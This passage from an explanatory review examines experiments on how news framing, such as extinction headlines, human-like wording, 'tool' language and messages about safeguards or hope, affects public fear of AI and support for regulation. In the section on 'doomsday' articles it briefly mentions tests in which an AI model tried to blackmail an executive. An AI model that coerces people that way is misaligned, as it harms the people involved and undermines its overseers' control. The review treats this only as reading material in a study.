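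An ordinary reader is unlikely to see five alarming headlines in a row. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) estimated that an AI-focused article in North American news had a 33 per cent chance of being negative in tone, against 13 to 15 per cent in other regions. If a North American reader picked five such articles at random, all five would be negative about 0.4 per cent of the time (0.331⁵), and a negative article may not be about catastrophe. Readers don't pick at random, and someone whose feed favours alarming stories may well see five in a morning, but most people would see them mixed with favourable and neutral ones.

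### The claim that extinction warnings distract

Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test a common complaint about the alarming account, that speculation about extinction draws attention away from documented harms such as bias. The complaint appeared in a June 2023 *Nature* editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Some critics add that this distraction suits technology companies. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replied to the editorial that people can care about both kinds of risk, and that responsible regulation has to deal with both.

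The existential headlines generally did not lower readers' ratings of immediate harms, as they should have if such headlines distracted individual readers from those harms. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harm in the table are above zero. In Study 1, the headlines made AI seem significantly more capable of causing immediate harm, perhaps because a frightening story about AI makes people warier of the technology in general.

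The exception is the −0.42 in Study 2, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms lower. This effect narrowly missed significance after correction (0.051 against a threshold of 0.05). It is plausible, because a biased hiring program may seem minor to someone who has just read about a catastrophe. But the larger Study 3 found a small effect in the opposite direction. Its coefficient and unadjusted p-value imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.4, which rules out a fall as large as 0.42 among its American participants. The interval for likelihood ratings runs from about −0.2 to 0.3. These null results are reasonably informative, since any distraction effect consistent with them would be about 2 per cent of the scale or less.

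*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. The cautious version is better because participants using a rating scale can give both extinction and misinformation a 10, whereas a parliament with time for one AI bill, or a foundation with one grant to give, must choose which to prioritise.

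Hoes and Gilardi asked participants in the first two studies to rank risks, which forces a choice. They write that bias, misinformation and job losses stayed at the top of people's priorities but give no figures for the rankings. Even complete figures would describe members of the public, not the institutions that most critics have in mind. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, makes the same distinction. It treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not as evidence about what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Testing that claim would require records of budgets, hearings and bills.

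### Vividness and perceived control

Another team wrote short, alarming stories about facial recognition bias, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the use of AI to design chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one following an individual victim and the other giving statistics on the scale of the problem. The 1,794 participants in the United States, Britain and Australia rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading one story.

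Concern rose after every story, and it rose slightly more (0.06 points on the concern scale, p = 0.016) after those with an individual victim. This difference is a version of the *identifiable victim effect*, people's tendency to respond more strongly to one person in need than to many. The researchers used *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate belief or impression. Vividness accounted for most of the difference. *Perceived control*, how far a person believes that they or society can direct or stop AI, accounted for almost none (0.002, with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.01).

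So a story can raise concern without making AI seem harder to control. Perceived control may still matter, since the two versions of each story were not designed to differ on it. Some other quality of the individual stories could explain the vividness result, because the researchers randomly assigned which story people read but not how vivid they found it.

The most compelling story in the experiment was hypothetical and described one person harmed by a nerve agent that AI had designed. Writers can make a future danger such as AI takeover vivid by inventing a victim, even though it has no real victims yet.

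### Why favourable texts are a poor test of reassurance

The favourable texts in these experiments were about AI's benefits, whereas Huang's message is largely about control. The favourable article in May 2024 left support for regulation unchanged, but this does not show that Huang's message would do the same. Bingaman and colleagues' hopeful sentence describes safer and better lives, and Brodeur and colleagues' text describes lower energy bills for buildings. Neither mentions an off switch, a sandbox or an engineer who can correct the system. The May 2024 article likewise set out what AI could do for people, and Hoes and Gilardi chose their favourable headlines to highlight AI's capabilities.

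People can easily believe in AI's benefits and still support regulating it. A reader persuaded that AI will improve diagnosis has no obvious reason to want less oversight, but a reader persuaded that engineers already have AI under control might. Favourable texts did not reduce support for regulation, which is roughly what one should expect whether or not reassurance about control would reduce it.

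Praise for AI could work against reassurance, because a system that can transform medicine also sounds powerful. In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) tested two versions of an article in Germany about a chatbot that gave patients better answers than doctors did. The *progress* version emphasised the benefits and AI's supportive role, so it came closer to describing a tool than the other texts did. The *risk* version emphasised uncertainty, harm and accountability. Among 862 readers, trust in AI was higher after the progress version. Because every participant read one of the two versions, the study can't show whether the progress article built trust or the risk article damaged it. It measured trust and willingness to use AI, but not support for regulation.

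Favourable texts have some merit as a stand-in for reassuring ones. In *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), participants rated favourable and unfavourable news articles about robots on a scale from "frightening" to "reassuring", and the ratings of the two kinds differed by 59 per cent. So good news about a technology can feel reassuring. Favourable articles are a tolerable approximation to reassurance if it works mainly by making people feel better about AI, but not if it works by convincing them that somebody can stop an AI system.

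The frightening texts have a related flaw. Bingaman and colleagues named their Pandora's box sentence after a type of message about technology running out of control, but the sentence predicts the end of humanity without explaining how it would happen. Everyone in the survey, including the control group, also read a definition of AI that mentioned computers "being able to think for themselves", so the experiment could not measure the effect of that claim about autonomy.

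To isolate the effect of reassurance about control, an experimenter would have to describe the same benefits to all readers and change only what they learn about control. For example, two groups could read the same article about AI diagnosis, except that one group's version would add that doctors can overrule the system and switch it off.

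## Experiments on calling AI a tool or describing it as a mind

Many critics think the public misjudges AI partly because of the verbs writers choose. If a journalist writes that a model "thinks" or "decides", readers may imagine that it has a mind of its own. "The bank uses the model to sort loan applications" reminds readers of the bank's role. Researchers call wording like "thinks" and "decides" *anthropomorphic*, meaning that it attributes human abilities to something that isn't human.

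Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, describe several objections to describing AI in human terms. In 2022 Emily Tucker, who directs a privacy centre at Georgetown Law, said she would stop using the term "artificial intelligence" because it leads the public to overestimate the technology. Francis Hunger argues that human-like language feeds hype and hides the harm AI does. Others warn that people will rely on AI too much, or blame the machine for errors that its makers should answer for.

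If the complaint is right, human-like wording should produce both too much trust and too much fear. Someone who believes that a program understands her might follow its medical advice, or might worry that it will take her job. The expected effect on beliefs about control is simpler. Human-like wording should make AI seem more autonomous and harder to stop, so plain wording should be mildly reassuring.

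### Changing the wording but not the content

For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Betty Li Hou and three colleagues ran an experiment between January and May 2026. They gave American adults seven or eight pages of articles about either large language models, which run chatbots, or recommendation systems, which suggest films and products. Each set of articles came in a human-like version and a plain one. To write the plain version, the researchers replaced verbs associated with people, or rewrote sentences to describe people using the system instead of the system acting alone. For example, they changed a statement that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do" to one that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

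Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible for harm caused by AI, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, how much safety testing can achieve and whether AI is good for society. The researchers compared how much answers changed after each version. They excluded people who failed a reading test, which left 718 in these four groups and another 97 who read about AI catastrophes.

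Since a non-significant result may only mean that a study was too small, Hou and colleagues used *Bayes factors*, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data:

$$BF_{01} = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{no effect})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{some effect})}$$

A Bayes factor of 5 means that the data are five times as probable if wording has no effect as if it has one. Someone who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now put the odds of no effect at 5 to 1. By convention, a value above 3 is moderate evidence for no effect, and a value above 10 is strong. Values between one third and 3 are inconclusive, and values below one third favour an effect.

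The answer depends on how "some effect" is defined. For questions with a five-point scale, the researchers assumed that possible effects followed a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of half a point. Someone who expected only tiny effects would find the same data less decisive, because a tiny effect and no effect would produce almost the same responses.

With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. The table shows the two outcomes closest to the reassuring and alarming accounts.

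| Outcome | Articles about | Change after human-like wording | Change after plain wording | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that humans may lose control | Language models | −0.29 | −0.41 | 1.94 |
| | Recommendation systems | −0.75 | −0.69 | 4.88 |
| | Both combined | −0.52 | −0.55 | 7.14 |
| Confidence in safety testing | Language models | 0.18 | 0.27 | 3.08 |
| | Recommendation systems | 0.16 | 0.13 | 6.09 |
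| | Both combined | 0.17 | 0.20 | 7.96 |

For loss of control, the combined difference between the two wordings was 0.03 points. The reported changes and p-values imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.08 to 0.14, so any average effect was probably small.

The result for language models alone is less clear. Belief in loss of control was 0.12 points higher after human-like wording, as the critics would predict, but the interval ran from roughly −0.03 to 0.27. The upper end is about as large as the effect of Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about extinction. Wording may therefore still have a modest effect on beliefs about language models, which are the main subject of public debate about losing control.

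The experiment also tested the effect of reading in a single sitting, whereas the critics often worry about years of headlines. About 89 per cent of the participants had already used a chatbot, so they may have had their own ideas about what such a system is. Participants read in both versions that nobody fully understands language models, and plain wording didn't make this any more comforting.

### The doomsday articles

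The remaining 97 participants read the "Doomsday" articles, excerpts about catastrophic AI risks, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and tests in which an AI model tried to blackmail an executive.

One session of reading changed some of their views. Average ratings of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points on a five-point scale (Bayes factor in favour of a change about 147,000), and confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 (Bayes factor about 37). Belief that humans may lose control fell by 0.14, but the Bayes factor was inconclusive.

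A change in the questions probably explains the fall, since it would be odd for articles about rogue AI to make people less worried about losing control. Hou and colleagues judged this condition only by comparing answers before and after reading, but they asked different questions about control each time. The first survey included the mild statement that AI can influence people's opinions, while the second included the much stronger statement that humans may be unable to turn off sufficiently advanced systems. People could become more worried and still agree less with the second set of statements.

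This explanation is more convincing because the other groups answered the same two sets of questions and their scores fell further, by 0.29 to 0.75 points. The doomsday readers ended up about 0.2 points more worried about control than people who read about language models (rough confidence interval 0.03 to 0.39). The researchers didn't plan or report this comparison, so it is only a hint that the articles increased fear of losing control.

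The testing questions also changed between surveys. For example, the first survey asked whether testing can eliminate flaws, and the second asked whether it can prevent unexpected outcomes. Confidence rose by 0.13 to 0.27 points in the other four groups, so the fall of 0.32 points probably understates the effect of the doomsday articles. The result for society is the most reliable because that question was identical in both surveys.

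In Witte's theory, fear leads to action only if people believe in a remedy. The doomsday articles may have made the threat seem worse, but they may also have weakened belief in one remedy, since confidence in testing was lower. Neither survey measured support for regulation, so it is unknown whether the articles increased or reduced it.

### Human-like wording and trust

The critics' warning about over-reliance depends on trust in products, which is a different outcome from fear of losing control. Inie and colleagues wrote short descriptions of 16 imaginary products in eight pairs, such as two legal advisers or two drones. Each participant saw one product in a pair described in human-like terms and the other in plain terms, then chose which to trust. Across two studies with 954 people, participants choosing for themselves picked the human-like description 2,544 times out of 4,985 (51 per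 cent), which was not significantly different from an even split.

Results varied by product. People somewhat preferred human-like descriptions of recommendation systems and personal assistants. They preferred plain descriptions of drones in the first study, where the human-like version presented the drone as acting with some independence. That preference disappeared in the second study, which described the same drones with biological metaphors. Perhaps people dislike independence more in a flying machine than in an app that recommends hobbies, but with so many comparisons the pattern could easily be due to chance.

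The participants' comments suggest that they cared more about human control or the damage a failure could do. Many favoured products they thought a human controlled, and some assumed human control when the description hadn't mentioned it. Others distrusted both products and picked the one that would do less damage if it failed.

In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable* (2025), John Dorsch and Ophelia Deroy gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. Some philosophers object to "trustworthy" because trust implies goodwill, which a car doesn't have. The choice of label had no detectable effect on how much people blamed the AI when things went wrong, how confident they felt about driving with it, or how much they accepted it overall.

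People who read about trustworthy AI were more likely to agree that automotive AI cares about their well-being (p = 0.003) and that it would be easy to learn to use (p = 0.048). Only the first result would remain significant after a simple correction for the eight questions asked. Dorsch and Deroy acknowledge that even this result may be a response to the guidelines' statement that trustworthy AI should care about ethical norms, rather than to the label.

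### Saying outright that an AI is autonomous

A writer can also say directly that an AI acts for itself, rather than imply it through verbs. For *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), Pauketat, Shank and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments with 2,702 Americans about Corion, a fictional office assistant. In the first experiment, half of the 254 participants read that Corion acts completely independently, can turn itself on at any time and once dropped its calculations to read about the wind. The others read that it never acts independently and can't turn itself on.

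Readers believed the descriptions, rating Corion's autonomy at 75 out of 100 after the first version and 12 after the second. After reading the autonomous version, a page about one fictional assistant, they also rated AI in general as more harmful, by about 0.48 points on a seven-point scale (8 per cent of its range). Support for banning advanced AI rose by about half as much, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.34).

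Pauketat and colleagues conclude from their four experiments that describing an AI as autonomous increases perceived threat but not support for bans. Describing it as sentient, or able to sense and feel, had inconsistent effects on both. The experiments with news articles found a similar gap between perceived threat and support for policy, but the policy questions in these four experiments didn't match the threat well. For example, one was about banning "AI-enhanced humans", which wouldn't stop an office assistant from acting on its own.

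The version in which Corion can't turn itself on is close to a reassuring frame. But the first experiment had no neutral description to compare it with, so the results can't show that this version reassured anyone.

### Naming the people behind AI

The FrameWorks Institute, a Washington think tank that advises non-profit groups on communication, has turned the criticism of human-like language into practical advice. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, then adding that it isn't conscious. It also recommends describing the people who choose the data, design the programs and use the results. A later toolkit, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), advises against saying that AI "thinks" or "decides", or portraying it as an unstoppable force.

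This advice reassures people about AI takeover to increase support for regulation. FrameWorks expects that people who stop seeing AI as an independent being will notice the companies and agencies behind it, and want rules for them. Huang gave the same description of AI, as software with no will of its own, but went on to argue against writing new rules first.

The FrameWorks Institute began with a pilot survey of 250 people. Participants answered nine questions about AI, read one of five definitions of it and answered the questions again. Afterwards, 21 per cent said their understanding had changed. The two most effective definitions, one of which described AI as a computer process and the other as lacking human awareness, reduced participants' focus on AI as sentient or conscious.

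The pilot had no untreated group. Some people might have changed their answers even without reading anything, because the first round had made them think. Others may have repeated what they had just read, since one question asked whether AI can develop consciousness.

Three larger survey experiments, with 7,867 American adults in total, included an untreated group that read no message. Two messages described the humans involved at every stage of AI development, and one of these added that human biases enter the results. They reduced the belief that AI doesn't need humans by about 4 and 6 per cent relative to the untreated group. One difference was significant at the usual 5 per cent threshold, and the other only at a looser 10 per cent. The researchers tested 14 messages on several sets of questions in the survey that included these two, so chance could have produced a few differences like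 these.

The surveys also measured support for policies such as independent audits of training data, but the published graphs cover only beliefs about AI. They therefore don't show whether seeing the people behind AI leads the public to want rules for those people, which is what matters most to FrameWorks. The belief the messages changed, that AI needs humans to build it, is also different from a belief about control. Someone could hold it and still fear that the builders will lose control of AI.

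The clearest sign of reassurance comes from focus groups and interviews in which some participants first argued that AI thinks for itself and might one day take over. FrameWorks Institute reports that they were "seemingly reassured" after reading that AI has no consciousness, and began to discuss it as a technology people can control. The focus groups had only 36 members, and people in a group may go along with a statement the organisers have just shown them.

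If this reassurance works, it may work for a bad reason, because a system doesn't need to be conscious to cause harm that people can't stop. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is about a superintelligence's actions rather than its feelings. FrameWorks also warns that people who hear that AI lacks human awareness may conclude that it is objective and free of error. People also didn't learn from a definition alone that AI can be biased.

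The age of the data is a further reason for caution. FrameWorks published its advice in 2026 but did the fieldwork between 2022 and 2024. The three survey experiments ran from July 2022 to March 2023, so they began before ChatGPT was released and ended about four months after. Describing AI as "a computer process that finds patterns" may be less convincing to someone who has since watched an AI system plan and carry out a task.

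### Does the word "tool" reassure people?

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) more directly tested the effect of calling AI a tool. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 Americans without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three short videos or no video. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools and explained what tasks they suit, and the third presented them as companions with intentions of their own. All participants then rated how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired.

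The companion video raised these ratings, making language models seem more like minds. The tool and machine videos did not lower the ratings compared with no video, but they did affect people's trust in the models' answers and their feelings towards the models. A second study with 604 people nine months later produced the same pattern.

One explanation is that many people already think of AI as a tool, so they learn little from a video that describes it as one. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected about 11,800 metaphors for AI from Americans between May 2023 and August 2024. "Tool" was one of the 20 most common types, along with "brain", "thief" and "god".

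The metaphors also became 41 per cent warmer over the period and 34 per cent more human-like, on an automated measure of whether "he" or "she" would fit the description better than "it". People who described AI in warmer and more human-like terms tended to trust it more, so these changes didn't simply reflect growing alarm. People who called AI a thief trusted it less, even though that metaphor is also human-like. People may therefore care more about what they think an agent intends than about whether it is an agent. Cheng and colleagues found correlations, however, and people may choose a friendly metaphor because they already trust AI.

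The word "tool" probably does little by itself to reassure people about losing control. The evidence is indirect, since Chen and colleagues asked about mental capacities and trust, not danger or regulation, and Hou's plain articles avoided human-like language but included no assurance that anyone was in control. Still, neither plain wording nor a five-minute video about tools had the effect we would expect if the word were strongly reassuring. The description of Corion changed views of AI's harmfulness when it included a definite claim about what the system could do. If Huang's account calms listeners, the reason is more likely his claim that engineers can isolate AI in a sandbox than his calling it software.

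## Experiments that vary safeguards, human control and hope

In a University of Oxford master's dissertation written before 2025, Johanna Roniger compared a purely frightening account of AI with one that also offered hope of reducing the danger. She randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three each read a different article about AI risk, and a control group read none of them.

All three articles said that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems might cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by getting out of control. The *fear* article covered only the risks. The *hope* article was more optimistic and highlighted promising efforts to reduce those risks. The *mixed* article began with fear and moved on to hope.

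The fear article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. Participants rated existential risk from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). In the control group, 2 per cent chose 7, compared with 9 per cent of those who read the fear article. They were also a third as likely as the control group to choose 1. The fear article's effect might have been larger if readers had found it as credible as the other two articles.

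Participants also said whether they would support a federal agency regulating AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. All three articles raised support above the control group's. Support was highest after the hope article, but the differences between the three articles were not statistically significant. With about 300 people in each group, a real difference of 0.1 standard deviations would reach significance only about 23% of the time, so the hope article may have a small advantage that the study could not confirm.

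Roniger attributes the result to fear and hope articles working in different ways. People who felt more afraid were more likely to support regulation. People who read the hope article had more confidence that regulation would work and found the article more credible, which seems to have made up for their lower fear. But she randomised only the articles, not people's confidence in regulation, and people who already favour regulation may be more willing to believe that it works.

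The fear article increased support without offering a remedy, which fits Tannenbaum and colleagues' finding that fear appeals usually persuade somewhat without one. But a few minutes later, the survey question about a federal agency offered a familiar remedy to any readers who had finished the article with no idea what to do.

Support for a six-month pause in some AI development followed a different pattern. The fear article raised it most, and people who felt hopeful were less likely to support a pause. Hopeful people therefore seem to prefer a regulator to a pause, perhaps because a pause appeals less to people who think other efforts are working.

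Roniger wrote one article for each emotional tone and acknowledges that the articles also differed in other ways. She also says she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. No later experiment appears to have repeated hers. The May 2024 experiment with news articles supports part of the result, since its unfavourable article raised support for federal regulation without offering hope. In focus groups run by a consultancy, the favoured message also moved from dangers to government remedies, according to Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026). Neither study compared fear alone with fear plus hope in a randomised experiment, so the evidence for adding hope still comes from one student's study.

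### Admitting a danger and denying it

The hope article might sound like reassurance, but it differs from a reassuring frame. Compare two invented statements:

- "AI could escape human control, but compulsory testing would make that much less likely."
- "Engineers already have AI under control."

A worried reader might take comfort from an account that admits AI is dangerous but says it can be controlled if it is tested, or from one that denies the danger. The first gives the reader a reason to want compulsory testing, while the second makes testing seem unnecessary. In Witte's extended parallel process model, admitting a danger and offering a remedy keeps the sense of threat high and adds a sense of efficacy, whereas denial lowers the sense of threat and makes a remedy seem pointless. Being frank about a vaccine's side effects differs from denying them in much the same way.

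Roniger's results don't suggest that Huang's message would increase support for regulation, because nobody in Roniger's experiment read that the danger was unreal or already under control.

Support for bans also varied with the alternative offered. In June 2026 an advocacy group polled 1,007 likely American voters for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). When the only alternative was no regulation, 63 per cent chose to ban AI more powerful than today's until research proved it safe, compared with 21 per cent when the alternative was compulsory safety standards. Support for banning local data centres fell from 57 to 38 per cent when the alternative included rules for the AI systems inside them.

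These answers suggest that many people who choose a ban would instead accept a credible way to keep AI under control, so a promise of control backed by law could weaken support for a ban while increasing support for regulation. The answers don't show that anyone became less afraid, since someone who thinks AI is very dangerous may prefer a ban to nothing and standards to a ban.

The same poll found that 86 per cent wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems and 6 per cent did not. The AI Policy Institute gave no argument against the switch and did not explain how it would work, so it was easy to agree. The result also does not show how people would respond if a company told them its systems already had one.

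### Taking control away

The experiments with favourable news texts described AI's benefits without mentioning control. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, came much closer to isolating control by giving several groups the same description of benefits but telling each group about a different problem. They based the problems on *principal-agent theory*, which covers cases where one party (the principal) hands a task to another (the agent) whose work it can't fully observe. In this case, citizens rely on a government, which may in turn rely on an AI system.

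The researchers preregistered the experiment and analysed answers from 1,198 people in Britain. Each participant read three scenarios in random order, about tax returns, welfare claims and bail decisions. For each one, the researchers randomly chose one of five versions:

- Officials or judges do the work, often slowly or inconsistently.
- AI does much of the work, with benefits such as speed and consistency.
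- AI brings the same benefits, but the government comes to depend on it and loses the human expertise to take over again (*dependency*).
- AI brings the same benefits, but people can hardly challenge its decisions (*contestability*).
- AI brings the same benefits, but nobody can tell how it reaches its decisions (*assessability*).

After each scenario, participants rated their trust in government and their sense that they and their country were losing control. Both scales ran from 1 to 7, and the table gives the estimated averages.

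| Version | Trust in government | Sense of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Human decisions | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| Benefits and dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| Benefits and poor contestability | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| Benefits and poor assessability | 2.66 | 5.43 |

Mentioning any of the three problems alongside the benefits lowered trust by about a point and raised the sense of losing control by about 0.9 points, or 15 per cent of the scale's range. After the dependency version, 82 per cent of answers were on the "losing control" side of the midpoint, compared with 45 per cent after the human version. Between 66 and 71 per cent of people who read about one of the problems wanted the state to use less AI.

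Compared with the human version, the benefits version raised trust in the government by half a point but also raised the sense of losing control by 0.36. Good news about an AI system can evidently increase trust while making people feel less in charge, which is another reason not to treat a favourable message as reassurance about control.

The effects of the three problems are large, but the questions probably inflated them. Participants had to imagine that their own country worked as described, then rate statements about "this country", so some may have answered about the imagined country. One statement was that "anonymous forces" beyond the participant's control made decisions affecting their life. The contestability version of the tax scenario described decisions by "an anonymous machine", so participants who read it may have agreed with the statement simply because they had understood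 the story.

The stories also described more than a loss of control. The tax and welfare versions included staff cuts, uncorrected mistakes and suspicions that the system favoured some groups over others. Problems with dependency, contestability and assessability all had nearly the same effect, so people may have reacted to a generally bleak story instead of to the specific problem.

Wuttke and colleagues included human oversight only in a form that fails. In the contestability version of the tax scenario, a human auditor must officially sign every assessment, but has so many to deal with that the signature becomes a "rubber stamp". No version had an official with the time and authority to overrule the machine, so the experiment tested only the effect of losing control.

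*Balancing automation and discretion* (2026) compared three levels of human involvement by having 43 people use a self-service kiosk to renew an identity document and apply for social housing. Either AI decided alone, AI decided under human supervision, or a human decided with advice from AI. The differences in participants' ratings were not statistically significant, but with about 14 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only very large effects. In interviews, participants said they wanted oversight to be more than symbolic. They also wanted to explain their circumstances before a decision and to be able to appeal afterwards.

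If these interviews are a guide, telling people that "a human is in the loop" may not reassure them much unless they also learn what the human can do. That would fit how Slovic's students reacted to outsiders' power over a nuclear plant.

### Adding and removing safeguards

Another survey, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), included a small experiment that tested both the presence and the absence of safeguards. It covered 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. *Subjective experience* is the capacity to perceive and feel things, including pleasure and pain, from one's own point of view.

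Participants imagined working at a technology company ten years in the future and coming to believe that its largest AI model had subjective experience. One group learned nothing more. Another learned that there were no safeguards or norms to make painful experiences less likely for the AI, and a third learned that there were. Everyone then rated their support for the project from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support).

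| What participants learned | AI researchers: average | AI researchers: in support | Public: average | Public: in support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about safeguards | 0.52 | 54% | 0.04 | 42% |
| No safeguards | −0.60 | 22% | −0.70 | 21% |
| Safeguards in place | 0.54 | 56% | 0.25 | 48% |

Learning that there were no safeguards lowered support by 0.90 points across both samples, while learning that there were safeguards made no significant difference compared with learning nothing. Among the public alone, support was 0.21 points higher with safeguards (rough 95 per cent confidence interval −0.03 to 0.45), so a modest benefit is possible. Among the researchers, the difference was almost exactly zero.

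One explanation is that people assume a large company has some safeguards unless they hear otherwise, so confirming this adds little. Another is that bad news affects people more than good news, as Slovic's asymmetry principle predicts. An experimenter could distinguish the two by asking the group told nothing about safeguards whether they thought the project had any.

The result may not apply to AI takeover, because the safeguards in this experiment were for protecting the AI from suffering rather than for protecting people from the AI. Participants may have opposed the project without safeguards out of compassion or because they thought its managers were callous. Some may also have feared a suffering AI, since 59 per cent of public respondents in the same survey agreed that systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it.

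Support for a project is also different from support for regulation. Someone could approve of a project because it has safeguards and still want a law requiring every company to have them.

### Hope and agreement among scientists

Roniger's hope article gave people more confidence that regulation would work. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026), published in *Science Communication*, reports two preregistered experiments that examined confidence in scientists instead. The experiments were based on the *gateway belief model*, which holds that telling people scientists agree about something first changes how much agreement they perceive, then their own beliefs and feelings, and finally their support for action.

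The messages led people to perceive more agreement among scientists. This perception was associated with more favourable beliefs about AI and more hope, which were in turn associated with greater support for AI research and greater willingness to raise awareness. The messages worked more through beliefs when *collective scientific efficacy* (the perceived ability of scientists to work together effectively) was low, and more through hope when it was high.

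These were indirect effects, which can be small even when a message clearly changes the first belief in the chain. Suppose a message raises perceived agreement by 0.5 standard deviations, each standard deviation of perceived agreement raises hope by 0.3, and each standard deviation of hope raises support by 0.3. The message then raises support through hope by 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.045 standard deviations, about a tenth of its effect on perceived agreement.

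Research on climate change shows a similar pattern. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* included 10,527 people. The standard message reduced misperceptions of how much scientists agree by 0.47 standard deviations. It strengthened beliefs about climate change by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations and had no direct effect on support for public action.

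The *Science Communication* results are also about support for AI research, so they can't show whether confidence in scientists makes people want more regulation or less. A hopeful person might think that scientists will solve the problems without new laws, or that their solutions are worth making compulsory.

A consensus message about control would face a more basic problem, because researchers such as Christiano and Narayanan disagree and there is no consensus. Telling people that scientists agree AI is under control might persuade them, but it would be false.

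### The missing comparison

No researchers appear to have randomly assigned people to read either that AI is under control or that it may escape control, and then measured their support for regulation. Nor do any appear to have told some people that a powerful AI system had an off switch or independent testing, told others that it lacked that protection, and compared how much regulation each group wanted.

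Pauketat and colleagues came closest when they varied the independence of Corion, the fictional office assistant, and measured support for a ban. But a claim about one office assistant is much narrower than a claim about AI in general, and people might still be able to stop Corion even when it was independent.

In Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people in seven countries compared possible arrangements for governing AI. The study randomly varied features of these arrangements, such as who would regulate AI. People preferred safety to innovation and public governance to self-regulation by companies. The researchers measured general support for regulation before showing anyone the arrangements, so it was background information, not an outcome of the experiment.

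Surveys give some idea of how reassurance might reduce support for AI regulation, an effect that experiments could test. In *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), one of the strongest predictors of support for legal requirements was whether people thought current regulation was adequate. People who feared that AI might become uncontrollable were more likely to think current regulation was insufficient. According to *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), Americans who trusted the government to regulate AI tended to support more regulation, while those who trusted AI companies tended to support less.

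These are correlations, but they suggest that reassurance about engineers and reassurance about existing law could have different effects. Huang offers both. A listener could accept that engineers can isolate AI and still want a law to make sure they do, but someone who believes existing law already ensures this has less reason to want another.

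## Message tests by campaigns and consultancies

Campaign groups also test messages about AI, or pay consultancies to do it. They usually want to know what to put in an advert or a speech, so they measure different things from academics, and they don't always publish what they find.

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, sought funding on Manifund to find messages that would move people to act on AI risk. Its proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, describes a "mobilization gap": polls find that most people worry about AI and want more regulation, but few of them protest or join a campaign. The lab planned to judge messages by what people said they would do and by whether they actually did something, such as signing a petition. Hoes and Gilardi mainly studied how headlines affected people's beliefs, and a message could change beliefs without leading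 to action, or the reverse.

Consultancies often use *dial tests*, in which people turn a dial or move a slider while listening to a script to show which sentences they like. Online advertisers count clicks. Both measures are quick and cheap, but someone may turn the dial up for a stirring sentence and forget it by the evening, or click on a headline because it looks ridiculous.

A consultancy's results also usually belong to its client, who may publish only the useful ones. If a consultancy tests 20 equally persuasive scripts on small groups, one will score highest by luck, and the client may announce it as the message that works. Campaigns have a good reason to test honestly, because fooling themselves wastes their own money, but they have less reason to publish the results for scripts that failed.

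### Ranking the dangers

The message test in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* came from the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They want the public to demand regulation that would reduce AI's risks, including catastrophic ones, and were looking for the best way to get people involved.

In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Participants saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling as reasons to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person did this 15 times, so each message appeared about 3,500 times.

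Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. The abstract describes existential risk as the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This method, called *maximum difference scaling*, is good at ranking messages because people can't call all of them compelling. But it doesn't measure whether any of them works. It would produce a ranking of the 18 messages whether all of them or none of them would persuade people to sign a petition. No participants read just one message and then had the chance to act on it, and there was no comparison group that read no messages.

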